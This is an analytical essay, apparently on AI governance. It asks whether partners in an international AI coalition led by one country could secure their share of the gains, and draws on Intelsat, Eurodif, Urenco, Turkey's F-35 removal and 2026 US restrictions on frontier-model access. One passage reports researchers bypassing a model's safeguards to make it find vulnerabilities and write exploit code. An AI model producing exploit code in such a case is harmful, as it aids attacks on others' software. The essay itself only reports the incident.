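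| Leader's research grows tenfold, no cap | 600 and 40 | 6.25 percent | 6.25 percent | All 640 units |
| Same growth, leader's votes capped at 40 percent | 600 and 40 | 6.25 percent | 60 percent | All 640 units |
| Same growth and cap, but 540 units are outside | 60 and 40 | 40 percent | 60 percent | 100 of 640 units |

The cap restores the partners' votes, but their ownership still falls to 6.25 percent, because Intelsat limited how many votes a member could cast, not how much it could own. If the coalition paid out its profits by ownership, the partners' share of the profits would fall too.

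Sixty percent of the votes would also be less than the two-thirds that Intelsat required. The partners could stop the leader from changing the coalition's rules, but they could not vote to make it release a model or increase their access. Intelsat also let a decision pass with the support of all but three board members, a rule that would help the partners more if the board were small. On a board of nine, six partners could overrule the leader. A leader would therefore have good reason to reject such a rule, or to move its most important work elsewhere before the partners use it.

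Intelsat did little to stop members from moving to other systems. A member that wanted a separate international satellite system had to consult the others about technical interference and "significant economic harm", but the others could only make recommendations. Members did not have to consult about systems used solely for national security. Domestic satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001.

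These exits partly helped Intelsat's weaker members by bringing alternatives and lower prices. An exit by the leader of an AI coalition would be more dangerous if only the leader could afford to build a better system. An exemption for national security would be especially easy to abuse, since the research most likely to produce a decisive lead would also be the easiest to describe as military. The leader could then do that research on 540 of the 640 units, while the board on which the partners had a majority governed only the other 100.

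### What the partners would hold

A usage-based stake would still be worth having. Intelsat charged every member the same rate for the same kind of use, so small countries did not have to bargain for a fair price. Members also earned a return on their capital, received technical information, and had enough votes that the United States had to seek support from other members. Similar rights in an AI coalition would protect partners from many ordinary disputes over prices, budgets and contracts, as long as the leader still did most of its work within the coalition.

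Intelsat's early 17 percent limit on new members kept the American share above half. An AI coalition could do the opposite and guarantee that the leader's partners together always held at least, say, 40 percent of the ownership and votes, however much computing the leader used. MacAskill's AI version of Intelsat, which ties votes to investment, would need a similar minimum, because a leader that grew rich could invest more than everyone else.

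Even then, the floor would apply only to the common system, and the leader would still decide how much of its computing to put into it. Partners should therefore ask for a limit on computing outside the coalition as well as a minimum share inside it. Forethought leaves open whether members could enforce their commitments once one of them had a decisive lead.

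## Can members rely on output that the leader can withhold?

Owning part of a shared plant does not guarantee a share of its output. In the 1970s, Iran helped finance Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France. It eventually got its money back and remained a shareholder, but it never received any uranium. The French government could refuse a delivery without damaging the business because Eurodif's plant and output were in France, whereas Intelsat needed ground stations in other countries. American allies faced a milder form of this problem in 2026, when the US government twice restricted their access to new AI models and relaxed each restriction within weeks.

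### Iran's tenth of a French plant

Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope uranium-235 for most power reactors, so enrichment plants raise the proportion. Bombs need a much higher proportion, but the same technology can produce it. Governments therefore have good reason to limit who learns how enrichment works.

Eurodif's founders put its enrichment plant in France, which already had nuclear weapons, and sold the enriched uranium to the countries that had paid for the plant. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* lists the five partners in 1973 as Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain. France's four partners would buy all their enrichment from Eurodif, but they had no part in running the plant and no access to its technology. Members of an AI coalition that closed their own frontier programmes and used the leader's models remotely would be in much the same position.

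In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, and in return Iran could buy 10 percent of the enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

Iran also owned about a tenth of the company indirectly. Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a 1977 American report that said a holding company called Sofidif owned 25 percent of Eurodif. Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif and France owned the rest. Including its direct holding of 28 percent, France had 43 percent of Eurodif. Iran was to have a larger share, 20 percent held directly, in a company that the partners set up in 1975 to consider a second plant.

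### The quarrel over the contract

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, initially had no interest in nuclear power. Iran cancelled its agreement with Eurodif and stopped paying just as the plant was starting up.

The French side argued that Iran had repudiated valid contracts. It said Iran owed more than the $180 million it had already paid, because the Shah had ordered further enrichment that the new government then cancelled. Eurodif and Sofidif sought damages and tried to freeze the loan repayments that France owed Iran, which made the loan possible security for claims against Iran. According to the summary of *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (1984), the French courts had to consider whether a foreign state's funds were immune from seizure, whether enriching uranium was a sovereign activity or a commercial one, and whether Iran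 had waived its immunity by accepting the arbitration rules of the International Chamber of Commerce.

Iran argued that it was owed the $1 billion it had lent, with interest, whatever had happened to the fuel contract. The two sides settled at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest and kept its indirect shareholding. French firms received compensation for their losses, partly through an export insurer.

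By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power, and it demanded enriched uranium under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was also under Western sanctions, and France refused to deliver.

France seems to have had the better legal case on the fuel contract, because Iran had cancelled first and asked for delivery after the date France said the contract ended. Iran still owned part of the company, but a shareholder normally has a claim on a company's profits, not its products. Iran's complaint about the delay was fairer, since the contract ran out while the two sides were still arguing over the money. Delay does little harm to the side that holds the product. A dispute over access to an AI model would become pointless well before 12 years, because the model would be obsolete in one or two.

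Eurodif is therefore evidence of how little a partner can do to obtain the product after a serious quarrel, whoever started it. It is a poor example of a leader cheating a loyal partner. A change of government can undo a partner's commitments as well as the leader's, and an agreement meant to last for decades has to allow for both. Eurodif did supply its other partners and went on to export fuel to almost 100 reactors around the world. But those partners stayed on good terms with France and were never likely to need much protection from it.

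### Money without uranium

According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007), the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran's atomic energy organisation was still a shareholder in Sofidif, which took part in Eurodif's supervisory board, collected its share of the dividends and distributed them to its own shareholders.

The table sorts Iran's position into money, access and a say in decisions.

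| Kind of gain | What Iran had after 1991 | Nearest equivalent in an AI coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and a share of the dividends, which France blocked in 2007 | Dividends from the joint project |
| Access | No right to uranium or to the technology | Use of the best models, or copies of their weights |
| A say in decisions | 40 percent of a holding company that took part in the supervisory board; the French company Areva held the other 60 percent | A minority vote on budgets or releases |

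France risked little by letting Iran own shares, because owning them did not help Iran enrich uranium. For the same reason, an AI leader would probably find it easier to pay Canada a dividend than to hand over its best model. Partners should therefore not assume that a leader that pays dividends on time will also deliver the model.

Iran could not fully rely on receiving its money either. UN Security Council Resolution 1737, which imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, required governments to freeze the funds of listed bodies, including the country's atomic energy organisation. In February 2007 a French decree required the economy minister's permission for payments to those bodies, and the government then refused permission for Iran's Sofidif dividend. France did not confiscate the money and could say that it was meeting an international obligation, although as a permanent member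 of the Security Council it could have vetoed the resolution.

Iran also probably got back less purchasing power than it lent. If all $1.6 billion had arrived at the end of 1991, the loan would have earned about 2.8 percent a year, while American consumer prices rose by about 6 percent a year. Iran may have received some of the money earlier, which would improve the return.

A refund also doesn't cover what the product would have been worth. Suppose a partner pays 10 for access to AI that would bring it 50. If the leader withholds access and returns 16, including interest, the partner gets back more than it paid but is still 34 worse off than if it had received access. A contract could set compensation at 50, but someone would have to measure that value and make the leader pay.

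Arms Control Today says that Iran treated France's refusal as proof that foreign suppliers were unreliable and as an argument for making all its own nuclear fuel. Eurodif may have been one reason Iran was reluctant when Russia later proposed that it give up enrichment at home and join a venture on Russian soil. Iran could have had other motives for wanting its own enrichment, with Eurodif as a convenient excuse. Still, an AI leader that wants other countries to stop building frontier systems would be making an offer much like Russia's, and each case of withheld access would make that offer harder to accept.

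### How Urenco differed

Urenco, the other multinational enrichment company, gave its partners access to the technology as well as the product. It operated under an international agreement among Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, while Eurodif operated under French law alone. Eurodif's foreign partners lacked critical technical information, so they would have found it hard to judge whether the company should invest in a new process, which would have made their votes less useful to them.

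A partner that understands the technology can also build its own plant if the others stop supplying it. That makes stopping less attractive, because the supplier would lose a customer and might gain a competitor. The treaty adds some protection, since a government that changed its own law would still have obligations to the other two. In November 2003 France bought into technology linked to Urenco when Areva, the state-owned company that ran Eurodif, acquired half of the Enrichment Technology Company.

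Urenco's members were three European allies. None had anything like a decisive lead over the others, and none went through a revolution and fell out with its partners, as Iran did. Urenco's success may therefore owe as much to its membership as to its design.

Sharing the technology also gives partners more opportunity to divert it. Eurodif's partners had little opportunity to divert technology or uranium because they stayed out of the plant. The Fuchs case showed that a trusted partner's scientists can be a danger. An AI leader with similar worries would choose Eurodif's arrangement and keep the model weights to itself. Even if the leader shared the weights, a partner would still need enough chips to run the model, so the weights alone would protect the partner less than enrichment technology protected Urenco's members.

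### The American order of June 2026

Allies already depend on American AI without owning any of it, and in June 2026 they learned how quickly they could lose it. On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

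Allied organisations hoped to get Anthropic's most powerful cybersecurity tools mainly through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 that had joined since April. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of the countries, which includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

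At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order covering its two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

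The government cited national security. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. The company had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but the order was so broad that a Canadian power company lost access on the same terms as a Chinese intelligence officer.

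Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fable came back worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

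The episode shows that Washington could cut off every foreign user of a leading model in an afternoon, with no notice. Nobody broke a promise to the allies, because no treaty had given them a right to these models. The episode is also weak evidence of what the United States would do with a decisive lead, since it had none.

### Who counted as a trusted partner?

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, were about to meet in Évian, France, when the order arrived. *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says the leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models. They mostly discussed it with Lutnick on the sidelines of a dinner on 15 June, and it was not yet clear whether the partners would be countries or companies.

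On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as a set of American organisations. When the government lifted the export controls on 30 June, the company was still working with officials to extend Mythos to more partners at home and abroad. Lifting the controls therefore did not give allies immediate access to the model they most wanted.

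Allied pressure may have helped to get Fable back, but the evidence is weak. The new filter is a simpler explanation, and American companies also wanted the model back.

Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. It also reports that in late June the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals, while the White House was still limiting their access to frontier models. Europe was offering some of what an AI coalition would ask of its partners, apparently without making access a condition. A European Commission spokesman said the Commission looked forward to more talks about Mythos and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

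A company's promise of access gives partners limited protection. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. By mid-July, CNBC had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic needed government approval for their lists of partners, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Either way, a foreign bank or power company with an Anthropic contract also needed the US government's continuing goodwill.

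NATO's members met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. European governments had been pressing for access to frontier AI models, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the official programme to barely mention who could use them. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate Mythos.

### Britain's turn to test

Britain lost some of that privilege in September. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and leading American companies had voluntarily let it do so before release. In June, Anthropic named the institute among the organisations that had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards.

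Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, reportedly the first time the company had done this (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, and Anthropic again said it was working with the government to include international partners.

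A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. That is a sensible reason for the delay, because a model that finds flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them. But Britain has the same problem, and each week of delay leaves its systems exposed for longer if attackers get a similar model.

The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Outsiders could not easily check what the policy was. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August.

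The request threatened Britain's say in decisions as well as its access. A tester that receives a model before release can ask the company to delay the release or strengthen the model's safeguards. After release, the institute can still warn British users, but it has much less influence over the product. An AI coalition that promised its partners "access for testing" without saying when could likewise give them access only after release, when they would have much less influence.

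On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, and Reuters repeated this the next day without confirmation from the White House (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). If the Telegraph was right, the restriction ended less than three weeks after it became public, whereas Britain waited 12 years after 1946 for full atomic cooperation. But the reversal only allowed American companies to share their models again and did not require them to, and the institute's access still depended on their consent and on the White House's tolerance.

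The quick reversals in June and October are mildly encouraging. They suggest that the United States sees some value in letting allies use and test its models, at least while it lacks a decisive lead.

### Making access harder to lose

The June order harmed the United States as well as its allies. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the Americans among them also lost access because the company could not separate them from foreign users. This gave the government a reason to settle the matter quickly.

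That protection was accidental, and it may not last. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that identify users' nationality. Suppose the leader loses 40 from a month's suspension, with 30 of that falling on its own citizens and 10 coming from lost foreign business and goodwill. Once companies can reliably cut off foreigners alone, the leader loses only the 10, and the allies' leverage falls by three-quarters.

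Partners could insist on notice before a suspension, and some could fall back on open-weight models, which the AI Security Institute found to be four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. They can also choose benefits that remain useful after access ends. A country that uses AI through the leader's servers cannot stockpile the model, as it could stockpile fuel under a uranium contract, but it can keep what the model has already produced. Glasswing's first members found more than 10,000 serious security flaws using an earlier version of Mythos, and any flaws they fix will stay fixed even if an export order ends their access.

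A partner that doubts the leader should therefore use its access early and heavily, on work such as repairing software, designing medicines or training its own engineers. It should be slower to build hospitals, power grids or armed forces that would stop working properly if the leader switched off the model. This limits how much the partner can lose, but it means giving up some of the most valuable uses of AI, which require daily access.

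## Does making part of the system give a weaker member leverage?

A workshare-based stake guarantees a member a part in designing, making or running the common system. It gives the member leverage only while the leader would struggle to replace the member's work. When the United States removed Turkey from the American-led F-35 fighter programme in 2019, Turkey was making about 1,000 parts for the aircraft. By January 2022 the programme had approved new suppliers for all but seven of them. The chips and chipmaking machines that partners would supply to an AI coalition are much harder to replace, but the leader might need many of them only until it had won its lead.

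### How a supplier and its customer can trap each other

Economists call this problem hold-up. The economist Oliver Hart illustrated it for the Swiss bank UBS with a coal mine whose owner wants a power station next door. Many power companies could build one, so at first they have to compete. Once one has built it, the mine's owner can raise the price of coal because the power station cannot move, and the power company can demand a discount because the mine has no other customer nearby.

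Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), traces this mutual dependence to specific assets, which are investments worth much less outside one relationship. Contracts cannot fully prevent either side from ending cooperation when something unexpected raises the stakes, because no complex contract can cover everything. A decisive lead in AI would raise the stakes a great deal.

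A partner could weaken its position by agreeing to make a part. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build, the leader promises to pay 130 for everything it makes, and nobody else would pay more than 20. Before building the factory, the partner can refuse any offer below 100. Afterwards, the leader can cut its offer to 21 and, ignoring running costs, the partner still does better to accept than to sell elsewhere. The partner can hold out for more only if the leader needs the part badly.

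As a remedy, Williamson proposed that the two sides exchange hostages, so that each would lose something valuable by cheating. The best hostages are worth a lot to the side that gives them and little to the side that holds them, so the holder has less reason to keep them. A partner's advance payment is a poor hostage by this standard, because the leader can spend it. A factory that serves only the leader is safer to offer, because the leader gains nothing directly by leaving it idle.

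The exchange protects both sides only while both hostages keep their value. If the leader finds another supplier, it has in effect taken back its hostage, but the partner's factory still has only one customer.

### How much leverage does a part provide?

A simple measure of a partner's leverage is the leader's loss for each month without the part, multiplied by the number of months the leader would have to wait for a replacement after using up any stockpile. The table also shows the largest share of the gains that this leverage could protect if the gains were worth 1,000 and the partner had no other way to hurt the leader.

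| Case | Loss per month | Months to replace | Months of stockpile | Leverage | Largest credible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The part is hard to replace | 10 | 24 | 0 | 240 | 24 percent |
| AI-aided engineering speeds up replacement | 10 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 3 percent |
| The leader also has a stockpile | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Nothing |
| Replacement is fast, but each month matters more | 100 | 3 | 0 | 300 | 30 percent |

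In the last case, the leader could lose more from each month of interrupted supply as AI becomes more valuable, so partners' leverage could keep pace with the gains even if replacement became much faster. But this works only if the leader still needs a steady supply and has not built up a stockpile.

The count of months should start when supply stops, not when the leader starts looking for alternatives. If replacing the partner takes 24 months and the leader prepares quietly for a year before breaking its promise, it goes without supply for only 12 months, which halves the partner's leverage. The cost of setting up the new supplier adds to the partner's leverage, but the leader pays it only once.

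### Turkey's place in the F-35 programme

Turkey was one of nine countries that signed a memorandum on the F-35 in 2006. Each partner's share of the supply work roughly matched the number of aircraft it was buying, according to *F-35 PEO* (Katz and Bertuca, 2019). This was close to sharing in proportion to contribution. Turkey planned to buy 100 aircraft, so Turkish companies had a substantial role.

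The Department of Defense's *DOD Sets Date to Begin 'Unwinding' Turkey From F-35 Program* (2019) reported that Turkey made 937 parts for the F-35, including many for the landing systems and the centre fuselage. Turkey was the only source for about 400 of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later counted 1,005 parts.

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because it had bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system designed to shoot down aircraft like the F-35. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019) said that the F-35 could not coexist with a Russian "intelligence collection platform" that would be used to learn about its capabilities. Turkey called this baseless. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the U.S.'s removing of Turkey from F35 Program*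 (2019) said that the United States had never answered Turkey's proposal for a working group with NATO on the question.

Turkey could have kept its place by giving up the missiles, as American officials told it in June 2019, a month before they removed it. The case is therefore a better test of whether making parts can protect a partner that the leader has a strong reason to exclude. It is a poor guide to whether the United States would cheat a loyal partner.

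The United States ended Turkey's participation in the F-35 program in July 2019, just after the first S-400 deliveries. It later terminated the 2006 memorandum, and the other eight countries signed a new one, according to Duvar English's *US officially notifies Turkey of removal from F-35 program*. A right not to be expelled from an AI coalition would likewise give a member little protection if all the others could leave and form a new one.

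### How the programme replaced Turkey's parts

Turkey had leverage at first. In April 2019, the F-35 programme office expected that losing the Turkish suppliers would slow the flow of parts within three months and delay 50 to 75 aircraft over two years. The programme delivered 134 aircraft in 2019, so the delays would have affected roughly a fifth to a quarter of two years' production at that rate.

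The United States reduced that leverage before it acted. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in June 2019 that the United States and other partners had spent six months preparing to replace the Turkish suppliers. By May 2020 the programme had found new sources for all 1,005 parts, although GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* reported that the programme was still assessing the effect of 15 of them.

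Finding a supplier was faster than getting its parts approved. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021) found that 95 percent of the aircraft parts and 76 percent of the engine parts had passed qualification, the testing that new suppliers must complete. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (April 2022) reported that all 817 airframe parts and 181 of the 188 engine parts had passed by January 2022, and that officials expected to finish in March. On that schedule, the whole effort would take a little over three years from the first preparations.

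If Turkey had stopped supplying parts in July 2019, fully replacing some of them would have taken more than two years. Turkey seems to have kept supplying them. The Pentagon stopped placing new orders in Turkey after March 2020 but allowed the programme to accept Turkish parts for aircraft due through 2022. The United States could therefore remove Turkey from the programme and keep buying Turkish parts until it no longer needed them.

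Turkey had good reasons not to retaliate. If it had stopped deliveries, its companies would have lost their remaining orders and it would have been harder for Turkey to return to the programme. Turkey also had much more at stake than the United States did. Lord said that it would lose more than $9 billion in projected work over the life of the programme. Daily Sabah's *Erdoğan tells Trump Türkiye paid for F-35s but jets never delivered* reports President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's claim that Turkey also paid $1.4 billion for aircraft it never received. Jennings reported in *USAF to take Turkish F-35s forfeited over Russian GBAD procurement* that the US Air Force arranged to take six of the aircraft meant for Turkey.

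The official figures for the cost of moving production vary widely and probably cover different kinds of cost. In July 2019, Lord put the one-time engineering cost at $500 million to $600 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD*. In March 2021, GAO reported an estimate of $108 million for establishing new suppliers, but the programme had not yet negotiated with them. By April 2022, GAO reported that the programme had spent $1.355 billion and planned to spend another $46.6 million.

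Even at the highest estimate, about $1.4 billion, the cost was affordable. It comes to about $570,000 for each of the 2,470 aircraft that the United States plans to buy. Turkey lost $9 billion of work, more than six times as much, although that figure is revenue, not profit.

It is hard to tell how much production suffered. Many aircraft were late in 2020, but officials blamed the pandemic, faulty fasteners, damaged fuel tanks and general shortages of parts. The pandemic may also have helped the programme replace Turkey, because it led the programme to postpone some deliveries, which reduced demand for parts while new suppliers were getting ready.

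Turkey's fellow partners had little reason to defend it, because some of them could take over its work. According to DefenceTalk, American companies would make the Turkish parts at first, but the Pentagon planned to open the work to other countries later. If two partners in an AI coalition made similar chips, each could be tempted to take over the other's work. The partners could agree in advance not to accept work taken from another member in a dispute.

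### Turkey's long way back

In December 2019 Congress made it harder for Turkey to return to the F-35 program by banning transfers of the aircraft to Turkey unless the administration could certify that Turkey no longer had the S-400, had given credible assurances that it would not get it back, and had not bought other Russian equipment that endangered the F-35. A year later the United States imposed sanctions on Turkey's main arms-buying agency. A Turkish official reportedly said in 2025 that the sanctions had obstructed the purchase of about $20 billion in spare parts for Turkey's older American fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026).

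President Trump announced in July 2026 that he would lift the sanctions, but several legal hurdles to Turkey's return remained (Fortune, 2026). On 1 December, Trump said Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s and would get F-35s. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said Trump could decide once the missiles had gone to another country, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. Turkey wants its original order of 100 aircraft on the original terms.

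Nothing was final by early December. Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials* reported on 3 December that talks would continue and that the 2019 law still applied. *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (Satam, 2026) reported that the two governments had not named a country that would take the missiles and that Saudi Arabia denied considering them.

Turkey's old supply work probably contributed little to this change, because the programme had replaced that work more than four years earlier. The Congressional Research Service points instead to Turkey's increased value as a NATO ally in its region, and Hürriyet Daily News mentions the closer relationship between Trump and Erdoğan. The United States also stood to gain something new, the removal of the S-400s from Turkey.

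### Would chips be harder to replace?

Partners in an AI coalition would start in a much stronger position than Turkey, because no other company can yet make ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, whereas the F-35 programme could find other companies to make landing gear. MacAskill counts this kind of control as "hard power" in his plan for an AI version of Intelsat. He would make the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them, and he suggests that they could threaten to withhold chips or machines if the United States refused to share control.

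Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, would not be a founding member. Forethought says this is meant to make China more likely to join. But the founders would then lack direct control over the supply whose loss would hurt the leader soonest.

The table compares the main inputs. The number of months the leader would need to replace each one is uncertain, and AI could change it.

| Input | What would happen if supply stopped | How the leader could cope |
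|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | Chipmakers could not expand their most advanced production, and existing machines would eventually need parts and servicing | It could keep using installed machines, but building a rival to ASML would probably take many years |
| Taiwanese AI chips | The leader's computing power would grow much more slowly | It could use the chips it has and expand production in the United States, where TSMC already has factories |
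| South Korean memory chips | Makers of AI chips would run short of the fast memory they need | It could buy more from Micron, an American company, though expanding production takes time |
| Japanese materials, such as the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits | Chip factories would have to stop once their stocks ran out | It could find other suppliers, but chipmakers would have to test each new material |

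Dutch machines therefore look like the hardest input to replace, and Japanese materials look like one of the quickest to run out. Korean memory seems the easiest for the United States to replace domestically, since an American company already makes it. These judgements don't consider how willing each maker would be to withhold its input.

The suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could respond to a Dutch embargo by blocking their export. Taiwan relies on American support against China, so it would take an enormous risk by cutting off the United States. Japan and South Korea are also American military allies. Each side can therefore hurt the other, which might keep both cooperating for years. But if AI made the United States far more powerful, its allies could come to need its protection more while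 it needed their chips less.

Faster engineering would shorten some delays more than others. The F-35 programme had identified new suppliers for all the Turkish parts about a year and a half after it began preparing, but took almost two more years to finish qualifying them. AI might quickly design a replacement for a Dutch lithography machine, but engineers would still have to build it, find out why it failed and produce enough copies. A cut from 24 months to three is therefore more believable for software or a simple component than for a lithography machine, unless AI can also speed up factories and physical tests.

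Moving production into the leader's territory would weaken partners more predictably. A factory in Arizona might still belong to TSMC and depend on Taiwanese engineers, but the United States would have the building and equipment. MacAskill expects an international project to help persuade TSMC and ASML to expand. Partners should care where the companies expand, because the same investment could either preserve the partners' leverage or give the leader a replacement for what they supply.

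### Would the leader still need the supplies after it won?

Chips keep working after delivery, so withholding new ones would slow a leader down without stopping it. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing and expects to add five a month. If supply stops for a year, it will still have 100 units at the end, 37.5 percent less than the 160 it planned. That would be a serious setback if a rival were catching up, but a leader with a decisive lead could probably tolerate it.

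The partners' leverage would recover somewhat as old chips failed or became obsolete, but by then the leader's AI might have helped it build its own chip factories. Britain similarly had less leverage once it had delivered its uranium, as did Russia once it had delivered its parts for ITER.

MacAskill's plan could unintentionally enlarge the leader's stockpile. One reason for the United States to join is that suppliers would give it priority for advanced chips and might guarantee it a certain number. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Both would increase the computing power available before the partners received most of their gains.

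The timing of the final agreement would add to the problem. The draft treaty in the plan is interim, and members would agree final terms within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. They could therefore be negotiating after the most valuable chips had reached the leader's data centres. MacAskill argues that threats to withhold supplies might not need to be very credible when the project is founded, because partners would not be asking much of the United States. The threats might have to be much more credible when partners asked for their share of enormous gains.

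Partners would do better to supply things the leader needs every month. Factories use up Japanese chemicals, for example, and their lithography machines need spare parts and servicing. Partners could also deliver chips gradually or limit how many months of spare chips the leader could hold. The leader could fairly object that a small reserve would leave it exposed to an earthquake in Taiwan or a Chinese blockade. A compromise might allow a larger emergency reserve in a third country, provided the leader could not simply take it.

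Partners that cannot keep their input necessary should ask for payment while the leader still needs that input. In the earlier example, a partner with leverage of 240 could credibly bargain for up to 240 now, but it should not accept a promise of 240 after the leader has built its own factory. Threatening to stop supplies gives the leader another reason to look for a replacement. The United States began replacing Turkish suppliers before the dispute was resolved, and it might respond to a threatened chip embargo in the same way.

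### Work that teaches a partner to build its own system

Some work remains useful to a partner after the leader stops buying from it, as the British scientists' work at Los Alamos did. Turkey seems to have learned less from its work on the F-35 about how to replace the aircraft.

Turkey is developing its own fighter, the Kaan, and reportedly wants operational versions by 2028 or 2029. Turkish companies once made 188 of the F-35's engine parts, but the current versions of the Kaan still use engines from the American company General Electric. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly notified Congress that it might sell Turkey about 80 of these engines, and nine members of Congress backed a resolution to block the sale. Turkey had experience building aircraft but still needed American permission to get one of the most important components.

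South Korea could make the memory for every chip in a coalition's data centres and still learn very little about training a frontier model. Its engineers would learn more by preparing training data, running experiments and working out why a training run had failed. A partner that wants to be able to build its own system should therefore ask for places on the training team, even if making components would bring in more money. It would also need enough chips of its own to use what its engineers had learned.

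The leader would have reason to object, because the partner's engineers could leak its methods or help a competitor. It could instead offer them work testing or adapting finished models, which would teach the partner to use AI better but not to build it. Skill in training models could also become obsolete within a few years, particularly if AI systems took over most of the research. The partner would need to keep its people on the main project throughout, because a team that left before the last few advances might not know how to reproduce them.

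## Does the threat to leave enforce the promise?

A partner that learned to build its own system could threaten to leave the coalition. That threat can win concessions early, but it protects only a small share of the gains once the leader can do nearly as well alone. France and West Germany tried something similar in the 1960s when they set out to build a satellite that could compete with Intelsat, but they had to ask the United States to launch it.

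### What each side could get alone

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond when an organisation lets them down. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Complaints usually have more influence when the people making them could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members who would have complained most effectively may go first.

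The strength of the threat depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it could get by leaving. Suppose the leader could make 50 alone, its partners could make 30 together without it, and the whole coalition makes 100. The partners will refuse any deal that gives them less than 30, and the leader any deal that leaves it less than 50, so the partners can get between 30 and 50. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of deals under which no group of members could do better by leaving.

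| | Leader alone | Partners alone | Everyone together | What partners can claim | Partners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lead | 50 | 30 | 100 | 30 to 50 | 30 to 50 percent |
| After the lead | 950 | 30 | 1,000 | 30 to 50 | 3 to 5 percent |

If the leader had promised its partners 40 percent of the gains, it would owe them 40 out of 100 before it took the lead, which both sides could accept. Afterward, it would owe them 400 out of 1,000 and keep 600. Since it could make 950 without them, it would do better to let them leave.

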